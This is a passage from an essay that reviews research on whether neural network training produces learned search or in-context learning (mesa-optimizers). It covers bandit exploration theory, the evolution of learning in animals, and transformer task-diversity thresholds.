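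John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose claims the essay criticizes, gave two further reasons to expect search. First, search problems contain smaller search problems. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can do both. Second, some heuristics speed up search across a wide range of problems, so an efficient searcher doesn't have to start from scratch on each one.

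Part of this dispute is about the word "search". In the essay, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing one. Wentworth defines search as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. A person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogy is searching in Wentworth's sense but hardly at all in the essay's. The limits on computation are mainly an argument against a network that tries huge numbers of candidates, and a much weaker argument against one that improves a handful of plans.

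### Getting there by small steps

Training may never produce a policy that searches, even if such a policy would score well and have a short description. Gradient descent works in small steps, so Hubinger and colleagues call a policy reachable only if a path of more or less steady improvement leads to it from the starting weights. Search could be hard to reach because much of the procedure may have to be in place before it earns any extra reward. For example, a network that generates candidate routes but can't evaluate them gains nothing from generating them. The toy model represents this kind of obstacle as a start-up cost of 2,500 bits, but a large enough obstacle could prevent gradient descent from ever reaching search, however great the benefit.

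*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) makes a similar point about training in general, arguing that gradient descent settles into one local minimum, where no small change reduces the error further, and cannot explore other regions that might hold better solutions. If a network relies on heuristics at that minimum, it may keep relying on them.

However, search might develop in stages that are each useful. In the grid game, a network could first learn to predict whether its next step will kill it, which would immediately improve its play. Predicting two steps ahead would prevent some further deaths, and comparing two such predictions would help it choose between routes. The Sokoban network learned to build and revise plans from reward alone, which suggests that gradient descent can reach something close to search, at least in a game whose rules never change.

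The network's design affects which algorithms training can find. A lookup table that learns a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, while a recurrent network can carry out a wide range of computations. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely when a network has greater capacity, meaning that it could implement a larger set of algorithms. A size limit can also make them more likely, because a network without room for a separate response to every input has to compress. Greater capacity therefore has a mixed effect, since it leaves more room both for a search procedure and for heuristics that make one unnecessary.

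Memory makes search easier. A network with no memory has to finish each calculation before its next action, whereas a recurrent one can save a half-finished plan and continue it at the next step, which gives it more computing time in total. The memory that a network needs to keep track of hidden rules could also hold part of a plan.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them. A penalty on running time makes storing answers more attractive than working them out each time. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can ever be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, so its size limits how much computation it can do.

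The part about size looks doubtful. A circuit can imitate any program that runs for T steps, using a number of gates that grows only slightly faster than T. If the circuit instead stores an answer for every possible input, the number of gates can grow exponentially with the input's length. Imitating a search that runs in much less than exponential time therefore takes fewer gates than storing its results, and the smallest circuit might well contain the search. A limit on computation therefore rules out wasteful search but not necessarily efficient search.

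Programmers can also reduce the benefit of learned search by building search into the system themselves. A game-playing system that already has a hand-coded tree search gains less from learning a second one inside its network.

### Why would training rebuild a learner inside the policy?

In a 2020 online discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski questioned why training would produce a policy that learns within a level. A reinforcement learning algorithm already estimates how valuable different situations and actions are, and uses those estimates to improve the policy. It seemed a bit absurd to him that training would build another learning procedure inside the network when it could simply make those estimates more accurate.

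Demski suggested that when rewards are rare, the outer algorithm learns slowly, and an inner learner might do better by giving itself more frequent feedback. He thought a more likely reason was that the outer algorithm's learning rate is too low or doesn't adapt to the situation, and an inner learner can adjust faster.

The two-lever problem shows how large that difference in speed can be. Suppose a memoryless policy has a single weight w and pulls the left lever with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is ½ when w = 0. After each pull, a standard training rule changes w by the product of the step size, the reward, and the slope of the chosen action's log probability. With a step size of 0.1, one win on the left raises the probability of pulling left from 50% to about 51%. Nine wins in a row raise it to only 60%, whereas a policy with memory can choose the winning lever every time after a single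 pull.

A step size of 10 would be fast enough at first, since one win on the left would raise the probability to 99.3%. But w carries over into the next level, where the right lever may be the good one. The policy would then keep pulling left and earning nothing, and a reward of zero produces no update. It would take about 150 pulls on average to try the right lever, and a level lasts only ten. The hidden state avoids both problems because it resets at the start of each level and can change completely after one observation.

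Hubinger offered a third reason in the same discussion. The training algorithm can learn from an action only after the policy has taken it and received the reward. If acting well in an episode requires learning during that episode, the policy has to do the learning. Another participant objected that a training algorithm can update the weights after every step. Anything the policy stores in memory affects its behavior only from the next step, and by then a weight update could in principle have made the same change. The objection seems right, which leaves the slowness of weight updates as the better explanation.

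On this account, small changes to the weights may be a bad way to move from one belief about the level to another. A network's hidden state isn't limited to small changes, because training can teach the network to jump straight to whatever belief the evidence supports. But weight updates don't have to be slow. A method called MAML trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps are enough to adapt it to a new task, without building a learner into the hidden state.

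An inner learner can also be faster because it is more specialized. One participant gave the example of Dactyl, OpenAI's robotic hand. A general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm trained a recurrent network to adapt to many variations of the hand within very few trials. The network adapts faster than the general algorithm, but it would be useless for learning the video game Dota 2, where the general algorithm would still work. Similarly, in a game with varying rules, the policy needs to learn only the kinds of rules that training contains, so it can leave out everything a general learning algorithm needs for other problems.

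Some participants did not find the result puzzling. A policy that plays Pong uses the ball's position to choose where to move, and a policy that plays a bandit likewise uses past rewards to choose which arm to pull. On this view, the result seems surprising only because researchers have traditionally called methods for playing bandits "learning algorithms".

Demski's example of weather prediction suggests how one kind of policy could gradually become the other. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a predictor needs one fixed pattern. If the length of rainy spells varies, it has to take recent days into account, and if the patterns themselves change over time, it has to keep working out which one currently applies. At some point, he suggested, it may be easier for training to produce a general ability to adapt than to store every pattern separately. This applies the compression argument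 to learning instead of search.

None of these replies explains why training would also produce search. One participant did describe an advantage that search would have over any number of weight updates. A policy that predicts the rewards of several actions before taking any of them can reject a bad one without trying it. The participant guessed that existing meta-learning systems did nothing so sophisticated, and Hubinger agreed that they probably didn't.

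## When does a fixed heuristic remain the better solution?

An inner learner can adapt much faster than weight updates can, but while it tests an unfamiliar action, it gives up the reward it could have earned from a familiar one. If levels are short or provide poor evidence about their rules, it may never make up that loss. The best policy then ignores what happens during the level and does whatever works best on average. Lange and Sprekeler worked out when this happens in a problem simple enough to analyze, then checked whether trained networks behave as predicted.

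### A safe arm and an uncertain one

Lange and Sprekeler use a two-armed bandit. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain arm has a mean reward μ that stays fixed during a level and changes between levels. Training draws μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, so the uncertain arm is worse on average but better in some levels. Its individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. A level lasts T pulls, which they call the agent's lifetime.

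A larger σ_p means levels differ more, and a larger σ_l means a policy needs more pulls to identify which kind of level it is in.

Always choosing the safe arm earns exactly 0. The alternative is to pull the uncertain arm n times, estimate μ, and use whichever arm looks better for the remaining T − n pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls is

n* = argmax over n of [−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]]

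The first term is the reward lost to exploring, which is 1 per pull on average. In the second term, μ̂ is the estimate after n pulls, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the policy goes on to use the uncertain arm. The expectation E averages over the values of μ that training might draw.

Without noise (σ_l = 0), one pull of the uncertain arm reveals μ. The policy then stays with that arm if μ is positive and switches to the safe arm otherwise, so each later pull yields max(μ, 0). With σ_p = 1, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of levels, by about 0.53 on average, so each later pull yields about 0.083 on average across all levels. Over 10 pulls, exploring yields an average total of −1 + 9 × 0.083, or about −0.25, which is worse than never exploring. Over 100 pulls, it yields about +7.2.

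| σ_p | Levels in which the uncertain arm is better | Return from exploring, T = 10 | Return from exploring, T = 100 | Shortest level in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | −0.96 | −0.58 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | −0.25 | 7.2 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 2.6 | 38 | 4 pulls |

With σ_p = 0.5 and 100 pulls, exploring loses about 0.6 on average, even though a single pull would always identify the better arm. The levels where exploring helps are too rare, and the gain in them is too small, to make up for the losses in the other levels.

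### Noise and the jump from ignoring to exploring

When payouts are noisy, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean, −1, and the average payout r̄ over the n exploratory pulls:

μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²)

Suppose σ_p = 1 and σ_l = 2. After one pull, the prior mean has four times the weight of the observation, so the pull has to pay more than 4 to bring the estimate above zero, which happens about 1.3% of the time. After four pulls the weights are equal, and the average payout has to exceed 1. In a level of 100 pulls, no number of exploratory pulls is worthwhile, whereas exploring would have earned 7.2 without noise.

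The best amount of exploration jumps as levels get longer. In this example, it is zero for any level of up to 163 pulls and four exploratory pulls for a level of 164. With 200 pulls, one exploratory pull yields −0.61, two yield −0.07, three yield 0.55, and the best choice, five, yields 1.05. At this length, a policy that never explores would therefore do worse with one or two exploratory pulls, even though it would do better with five.

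These figures depend on fixing n in advance. Lange and Sprekeler call their solution Bayes-optimal, but a policy that could abandon the uncertain arm after a terrible first payout would do at least as well, and might make exploring worthwhile in somewhat shorter levels. They justify fixing n partly by noting that their trained networks explored at first but soon made nearly deterministic choices.

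### Networks that learned not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks with the RL² method on many combinations of σ_p and σ_l, giving them the time elapsed in the level as an extra input. To measure exploration, they then tested the networks on levels where μ was always −1, which made the uncertain arm the worse one.

The networks largely matched the theory. Some explored and then chose an arm, while others chose the safe arm from the start, and the boundary between the two behaviors shifted with level length as the theory predicts. In the networks that explored, the hidden state settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. The other networks' hidden states settled into the same pattern either way, and these networks kept choosing the safe arm even in levels where the other arm was better.

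Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights, on levels of 100 pulls where exploring was slightly better than not exploring. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies. The dip in the return between no exploration and enough exploration would explain the split, because gradient ascent can stop on either side of it. An average over such networks would suggest moderate exploration, even though some never explore.

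A trained policy that doesn't explore may therefore be optimal, or it may be the result of a failure in training. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports this failure in problems where good play requires giving up reward early to earn more later. Leading meta-reinforcement learning methods that train on total reward get stuck there on policies that don't explore. Training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit did significantly better. The failure of trained agents to adapt in Alchemy, a benchmark with hidden rules that change between episodes, may have a similar cause.

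Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on how much training discounts later rewards. In the noise-free bandit with σ_p = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, exploring is worth −1 + 0.083 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or about −0.25, even if the level never ends, which is the same as its undiscounted value in a level of ten pulls. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) proposes three conditions under which a policy trained only to maximize reward will explore: regularities that recur, a memory of past interactions, and training that credits early actions with much later rewards. In its experiments with bandits and grid worlds, such policies sought information when both the regularities and the memory were present.

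### Longer levels, more distant goals

Lange and Sprekeler also tested whether the length of a level changes what a policy explores, using a 6 × 6 grid with three invisible goals. The least valuable goal was in the same place in every level. The medium one could be in any of five places and the most valuable one in any of 11, mostly further from the start. Reaching a goal earned its reward and returned the agent to its starting corner, so an agent that found a good goal could keep going back to it until the level ended.

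Networks trained on short levels repeatedly walked to the small, safe goal. Networks trained on longer levels first looked for the medium goal, and those trained on still longer levels also looked for the most valuable one. The possible locations were equally varied in every case, so the extra time alone was enough to turn a fixed route into a policy that learns.

The networks trained on longer levels also adjusted their behavior within a level. After finding the valuable goal, they returned to it by a shorter route than the one they had taken while exploring. When too little time remained to reach it again, they went to the small goal instead. Lange and Sprekeler regard this as clear evidence of model-based behavior, meaning that the policy uses knowledge of where its actions lead. The behavior shows that the networks learned within the level, but not that they searched, because the goal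 had only 11 possible locations and a network could have stored a route to each, along with the time it takes.

These policies earned less reward per step on levels longer or shorter than those they had trained on, and the drop grew with the difference in length. A policy that has learned to ignore its surroundings because levels are short won't necessarily start exploring when it gets more time. This could matter for robots, because a designer may want a robot to adapt quickly to avoid damage, but training it on short trials favors policies that explore too little to find the best behavior.

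### When animals evolve to learn

Biologists had asked much the same question about animals, with evolution in place of training and an animal's life in place of a level. According to Bergman and Feldman's summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), David Stephens proposed in 1991 that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. Evolution can build in the right behavior if conditions never change, and experience is a poor guide to what comes next if they change constantly within a lifetime.

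Whether a fixed choice beats learning depends on how often the same option is right across lifetimes and how reliably early experience identifies the right one. Suppose an animal has two options, and option A is right in a fraction p of lifetimes, where p is at least one half. Early experience points to the right option with probability q. Always choosing A is right with probability p, and following experience is right with probability q, so learning helps only if q is greater than p. If A is right in 80% of lifetimes, experience that is 75% reliable is useless, however much the animal remembers. If A is right in only 60% of lifetimes, the same experience is worth following.

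Dunlap and Stephens (2009) studied this question in the laboratory in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes an experiment on fruit flies over 30 generations that varied how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. The two factors together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. In a second experiment, which lasted 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue, smell or color, had been reliable for their ancestors.

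Learning can have drawbacks besides lost time. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) cites an experiment in which flies that had evolved to learn better competed less successfully for survival than other flies. A network's memory may have a similar drawback if it takes up capacity that the network could otherwise use for better reactions.

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated the process with populations of 1,000 individuals. Each individual had a ten-node network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its color. Individuals inherited their starting weights, could adjust four of them through experience, and then foraged for the rest of their lives, so spending longer on learning left less time for foraging. Between generations, the researchers changed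 which cues indicated good food.

When the change was small and came once in 100 generations, networks that didn't learn chose food about as well as those that did, and they gathered more because they began foraging at once. When the change was large and came in every generation, networks that didn't learn chose no better than chance. With change in every generation and a lifespan of 500 steps, the learning period typically evolved to about 17 steps. Learning evolved less often when the lifespan was 50 steps.

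Kozielska and Weissing held the learning period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. A random network gains nothing from learning at first, so evolution might otherwise have shortened the period to zero before the rest of the network could make use of learning. A similar obstacle could keep gradient descent from reaching search.

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that the biological predictions also hold in transformers. The study compared learning from examples in the input with relying on information stored in the weights. When fitting sine curves, transformers relied heavily on the examples if the environment was unstable and the examples were reliable, and much less if the environment was more stable. In a task with handwritten characters, how much they relied on the examples depended mainly on the examples' reliability across a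 wide range of instability, and instability alone did not make the examples worth using.

### Simple rules from limited resources

A policy can also learn within a level and still use a simple heuristic to decide. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2021) studied choices between two options described by several numerical features, such as films with different ratings and numbers of awards. The ideal method gives each feature its own weight, adds up the weighted differences between the options, and updates the weights after feedback. The researchers trained a recurrent network with limited computational resources to infer the weights across many such problems.

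The strategy the network learned depended on the information it had in advance. If it had the features' ranking by importance, it learned to decide by the top feature alone. If the only information was that higher values were better for every feature, it learned to weight them all equally. With neither piece of information, it learned a separate weight for each feature. In three experiments, the vast majority of human participants also used the two simpler strategies in the conditions where the model predicted them.

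Here "heuristic" means a strategy that ignores some of the available information, though it can still include some learning. The single-feature and equal-weight strategies each have one adjustable number regardless of the number of features, while the ideal method has one per feature. Binz and colleagues review earlier work in which such heuristics matched or beat more complex methods, especially when there were few observations relative to the number of features. A simple strategy has less to estimate, so a few misleading observations affect it less. A short level may therefore favor a policy that learns one or two important facts about the rules and relies on defaults for the rest.

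### Variety that a policy can use in time

Training levels can vary enormously in their rules and still favor a fixed heuristic. If the rules of the grid game with interacting tiles are hidden and each level ends after a few moves, a policy may do best by taking a detour over plain floor under every one of the billions of rule sets. For a given layout, the starting screen looks the same under every rule set, so the best first move is also the same. Training can store that move, and a search specific to the current rules doesn't help until the policy has some evidence of what they are.

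In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, the policy always knows which instance it is in, so the model leaves out the problem of identifying the rules. When the rules are hidden, whether a fixed heuristic remains better depends on how many rule sets the policy can tell apart in time to act on the difference. A designer can raise that number without adding rule sets by allowing more attempts per level, making the effects of actions less noisy, or printing the rules on the screen.

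Strongly interacting rules favor search in the toy model, but they also take longer to discover, which can work against learning. A few attempts may be enough to test every tile that matters in the version with four independent colors, but the same number would leave most of the 20 combinations of tile and approach unknown in the interacting version. The policy might then learn which combinations are safe along one route and repeat it, even though a longer level would reward it for learning enough to plan a better one. Levels therefore need to be long enough for a policy to learn the rules and then use them.

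## How much variety does it take, and is the change abrupt?

Even when levels are long enough for learning, training may contain so few rule sets that a policy can memorize them all and only has to recognize which one applies. Researchers have mainly used prediction problems to look for the point where this memorization stops, because in those problems they can change the number of training tasks while holding everything else constant.

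### Storing the tasks or solving them

In most of these experiments, a transformer receives a sequence of examples from one task, each an input with its correct answer, and predicts the answer to a new input. The researchers pick K tasks at random and train the transformer only on those. They then freeze its weights and test it on tasks it wasn't trained on.

Testing a predictor on a new coin can reveal whether it relies on stored training coins. Suppose training uses two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. A predictor that has stored both only needs to work out which one is being flipped. After three heads in a row, it gives heads a 79% chance, almost the same as the 80% from the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of heads in n flips. But if a new, fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100, the formula gives 52% and the stored-coin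 predictor gives 80%. This is because that record is 256 times as likely from the 80% coin as from the 20% coin, and the predictor has no other coins stored.

Both predictors learn within a level, since both use the tosses so far. But the memorizing predictor assigns probability only to its K stored tasks, while the generalizing predictor assigns it across the whole range those tasks came from.

The memorizing predictor is the better of the two on the training tasks. It is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, so by the theory of Ortega and colleagues, training to the optimum would produce it for any finite K. A network that does well on new tasks has therefore fallen short of that optimum, and an explanation has to account for why it falls short in a way that helps on new tasks.

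### The first task counts

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels with its own random linear map and shuffled the ten labels, so the right answer for a scrambled 3 might be "7". A network given one image at a time could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size. A transformer given a sequence of labeled images could handle a seemingly unlimited number, including new ones, once it was large enough and trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

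To see how the networks solved the tasks, the researchers compared accuracy at the start and end of a sequence. With few training tasks, accuracy didn't rise during the sequence, because the network had memorized the answers. With more tasks, it rose only on tasks from training, which suggests that the network was identifying a stored task. With the most tasks, it also rose on new ones. After seeing 99 examples, a transformer trained on scrambled digits reached 73.7% accuracy on new digit tasks, 62.2% on pictures of clothing, and only 19.4% on small color photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

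Memory mattered more than the number of weights. A transformer can look back at every example, while a recurrent network has to compress them all into its hidden state. The recurrent network in the same comparison reached only 25.4% on digits.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem in which they could calculate both ideal predictors exactly. A task is a list w of eight numbers. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the answer is y = w·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence contains up to 16 examples. The memorizing predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the K stored lists:

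ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

A stored list gets more weight the better it fits the examples so far. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits w directly to the examples while pulling it towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the earlier inputs, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The researchers measured the network's mean squared error, divided by eight, on old and new tasks. They also measured the mean squared gap between its predictions and those of each ideal predictor.

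The main transformer had eight layers and 128-dimensional internal vectors, and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it closely matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved smoothly towards those of ridge regression.

A threshold appeared only when the researchers increased training while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With 16,384 tasks or fewer, more training made the network more like the memorizing predictor. With 32,768 or more, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The smooth curve should therefore steepen as training increases, and Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become abrupt in the limit of unlimited examples per task. For a smaller network, with four layers and 64-dimensional vectors,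 the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

The threshold also grew slowly with task complexity, from roughly 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The number of stored tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with list length, so the network was doing something better than picking the nearest stored task. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and making the small network larger raised it, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' point that capacity also leaves more room for stored responses.

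### Two circuits learning at different speeds

A threshold can occur even when the network has plenty of room to memorize, as Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They gave K random items a label of +1 or −1. Each sequence showed 100 labeled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could recall the label from training or copy it from the matching item in the sequence. Networks switched from recalling to copying when K was around 10,000.

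In the simplified model of the network, the attention layer copies and the layers after it recall. Their outputs sum to z = z_recall + z_copy, and the probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two circuits are separate but train on the same error, so if one already gives the right answers, little error remains for the other to learn from.

Copying depends on two numbers. One is β, which sets how strongly attention concentrates on the matching item, and the other is w, the weight that the copied label receives. With n examples in the sequence, they initially grow as

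dw/dt = (c/n)(eᵝ − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/n)weᵝ

where c₂ is between 0 and 1, and c is the average probability that the recall circuit gives to the wrong label. Each number speeds up the growth of the other, so copying makes little visible progress for a long time and then appears suddenly. But c starts near ½ and falls as recall improves. If recall becomes perfect first, c reaches zero and copying never develops.

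The threshold is therefore the number of items at which recall takes as long to learn as copying. The time to learn copying grows in proportion to the sequence length n and doesn't depend on the number of items K, provided recall isn't learned first. The time to learn recall grows roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. Setting the two times equal predicts that the threshold grows as n^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy trained networks on sequences of different lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. In separate tests, the recall circuit could eventually memorize 50,000 items, so limited capacity can't explain a threshold at 10,000.

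The model also predicts that small differences in the starting weights greatly change how soon copying appears. The researchers trained about 250 networks with K close to the threshold. Some learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few in between. Lange and Sprekeler found a similar split between networks that explored and networks that didn't.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

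Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the change without reference to circuits. They treat a network's output as a mixture of the two ideal predictors, pM + (1 − p)G, where M is the memorizing prediction and G the generalizing one. The share p is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γt^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

The first term is the advantage memorizing has from fitting the training tasks better. It grows with the number of training steps t and with ΔL, the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss on those tasks. The second term is the disadvantage memorizing has from being more complex. The researchers estimate the complexities C_M and C_G by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and C_M grows with the number of tasks because the memorizing predictor has to contain them all. The constants α, β and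 γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks, and this β is unrelated to the one in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like the simpler, generalizing predictor. As t grows, the advantage in fit can overtake it. Solving η = 0 gives the time of the crossover:

t* = [ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding more tasks makes memorizing more complex. It also reduces the advantage of memorizing, because a large sample of tasks resembles the full range. If α were ½, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL would make the crossover happen 16 times later. A network trained on enough tasks might not reach the crossover in any practical amount of time.

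With only three fitted constants for 11 training runs, the formula explained about 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, and it did nearly as well on a classification problem and on one about drawing balls from urns. This is strong evidence that the formula describes the networks' behavior, but weaker evidence that it explains the cause. As the researchers acknowledge, a program's compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to implement in a transformer.

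In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. This conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' claim that above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the threshold is the number of tasks above which memorizing takes longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training small networks for two million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold didn't move. But this test could miss a slow enough drift, and the two groups studied different problems.

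### A lower threshold and an upper one

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* partly reconciles these findings. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each task was a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. They found evidence for two thresholds in the number of tables, at about 94 and about 7,000.

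Below the lower threshold, networks memorized the tables without first learning a general method for using the current symbol. Between the thresholds, they learned the general method and later replaced it with memorized tables. Above the upper threshold, they seem to keep the general method indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the general circuit relative to how quickly it memorizes, as in Nguyen and Reddy's account. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the table in use raised the threshold tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognized task into a prediction cut the number of tables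 it could usefully memorize by a factor of ten.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. As K increased, the time that networks kept the general method grew faster and faster, on a curve that would reach infinity at about 7,000 tables. A separate extrapolation, from the share of tables that networks memorized, gives about 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such fixed limit. It predicts that memorizing eventually takes over whenever it fits the training data better, so the two accounts differ on what very long training would do above the upper threshold. Gautam Reddy co-authored all three explanations, so their agreement elsewhere is less independent than it may look.

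This experiment also bears on whether gradient descent can build a mechanism whose parts are useless alone. The general circuit has two main parts. The first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. The second layer uses those records to find earlier appearances of the current symbol and averages what came next. The circuit needs both layers, and during training the network's loss barely falls for a long time, then drops abruptly.

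Gibson and colleagues found that weak correlations in the data start the process. On average over the tables, the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to repeat the one before the current symbol, so attending to the previous position helps a little from the beginning. A similar weak correlation strengthens the matching step. Once both parts have grown enough to work together, the loss falls quickly. When the researchers removed the first correlation from the data, the part that attends to the previous position grew much more slowly at first, as their theory predicted. Gradient descent can therefore assemble a mechanism from interdependent parts if each part reduces the loss slightly before they work together. It is unknown whether anything similar would help it assemble a search procedure.

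The thresholds in these experiments range from 94 to more than 30,000, and they are hard to compare because a "task" can be a whole table of probabilities, a list of eight numbers, or a single item to memorize. None of them is an estimate of how many rule sets a game would need.

Whether the change looks abrupt depends on what one plots. In a single training run, the general method usually appears suddenly. Near a threshold, separate runs often split, with some learning the general method and others not. For a fixed amount of training, though, performance can change smoothly with the number of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues found.

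### Different kinds of task

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, distinguish adding more tasks of the same kind from adding new kinds of task. Both increase variety, but they can affect training time differently. Kirsch and colleagues found that the general method took longer to appear when there were more tasks of one kind. Gibson and colleagues found that the time it took didn't depend on K once K was above the lower threshold. Adding new kinds of task can speed up learning. When Kwon and colleagues trained a transformer on three kinds of regression at once, its loss fell sooner than with any one alone.

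They explain this with a simplified transformer and tasks that share some structure. Suppose regression tasks can use 12 directions, meaning 12 independent combinations of the inputs that may affect the answer. A single family of tasks that uses them all equally gives each direction one-twelfth of the total variation. If the tasks are instead split into two families that each use eight directions, with four in common, each shared direction gets one-eighth of the variation and each of the others gets one-sixteenth. The network learns the shared directions sooner because they account for more of the variation, then learns the rest quickly. The delay before the loss falls is mostly the time it takes to learn what the families have in common.

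The same analysis shows how far the network can generalize. It handles tasks that combine directions from training, even when the combination is new. On tasks that use directions outside the training set, its error grows with the angle between the new directions and the training directions.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds a separate threshold for how widely the training tasks are spread. Its regression tasks lie on a sphere, and training uses only those within a certain angle of one pole. Transformers began to succeed on tasks near the opposite pole when that angle reached about 120 degrees (90 degrees would cover half the sphere). The threshold was nearly the same for tasks of different dimensions. Even a small patch of the sphere contains enough different tasks to produce all the others by combining them, so the rule from Kwon and colleagues'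 simplified model can't fully explain how full transformers generalize. But both results suggest that thousands of nearly identical rule sets may do less for generalization than a smaller number that differ widely.

### When the general method fades

More training can also remove the general method. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on 1,600 classes of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labeled images and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. The labels never changed during training, so a network could either copy the label from a matching image in the sequence or memorize the label for each class. To test for copying, the researchers randomly assigned new labels to the classes, so memorized labels no longer helped.

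Copying appeared, then faded as training continued, even though it was enough to solve the training task. The training loss kept falling throughout. Earlier work with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to see the fading. Most of these runs lasted up to 50 million steps. With more classes, copying reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect.

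The accounts of the threshold suggest why this happens. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying leaves little error for the recall circuit to learn from, so recall keeps improving, but very slowly. Once recall is good enough, a penalty on large weights shrinks the copying circuit, because that circuit no longer reduces the error enough to offset the penalty on its weights. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, fading is the crossover at t*.

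The role of that penalty is unsettled. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced fading by penalizing the attention weights more heavily than the others, but Singh and colleagues found that penalizing weights seemed to prevent fading. A penalty on every weight also discourages memorizing, which may be why the results differ, though Nguyen and Reddy say the effects on different circuits are hard to separate in larger networks.

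Later work shows that a network may still use the context after copying has faded. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the replacement strategy uses stored knowledge, rather than the sequence, to match labels to images, but still uses the sequence to identify which labels are present. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences while the balance shifted. Gibson and colleagues' networks likewise kept using the sequence to identify which table applied after they had memorized the tables.

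In-context learning doesn't always fade, either. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) predicts that it fades when using the context becomes less accurate than using information stored in the weights. In the paper's synthetic experiment, where the context was always relevant, in-context learning never faded. In an experiment with handwritten characters, where only half the examples in a sequence were relevant, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

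### From predicting answers to choosing actions

In all of these experiments, the network gets examples no matter what it does, whereas a policy in a game with hidden rules has to explore to get them. During training, a predictor is also shown the correct answer after each guess, while a policy sees only the reward for the action it took. Training with enough variety to make a transformer generalize could therefore still produce a policy that never explores.

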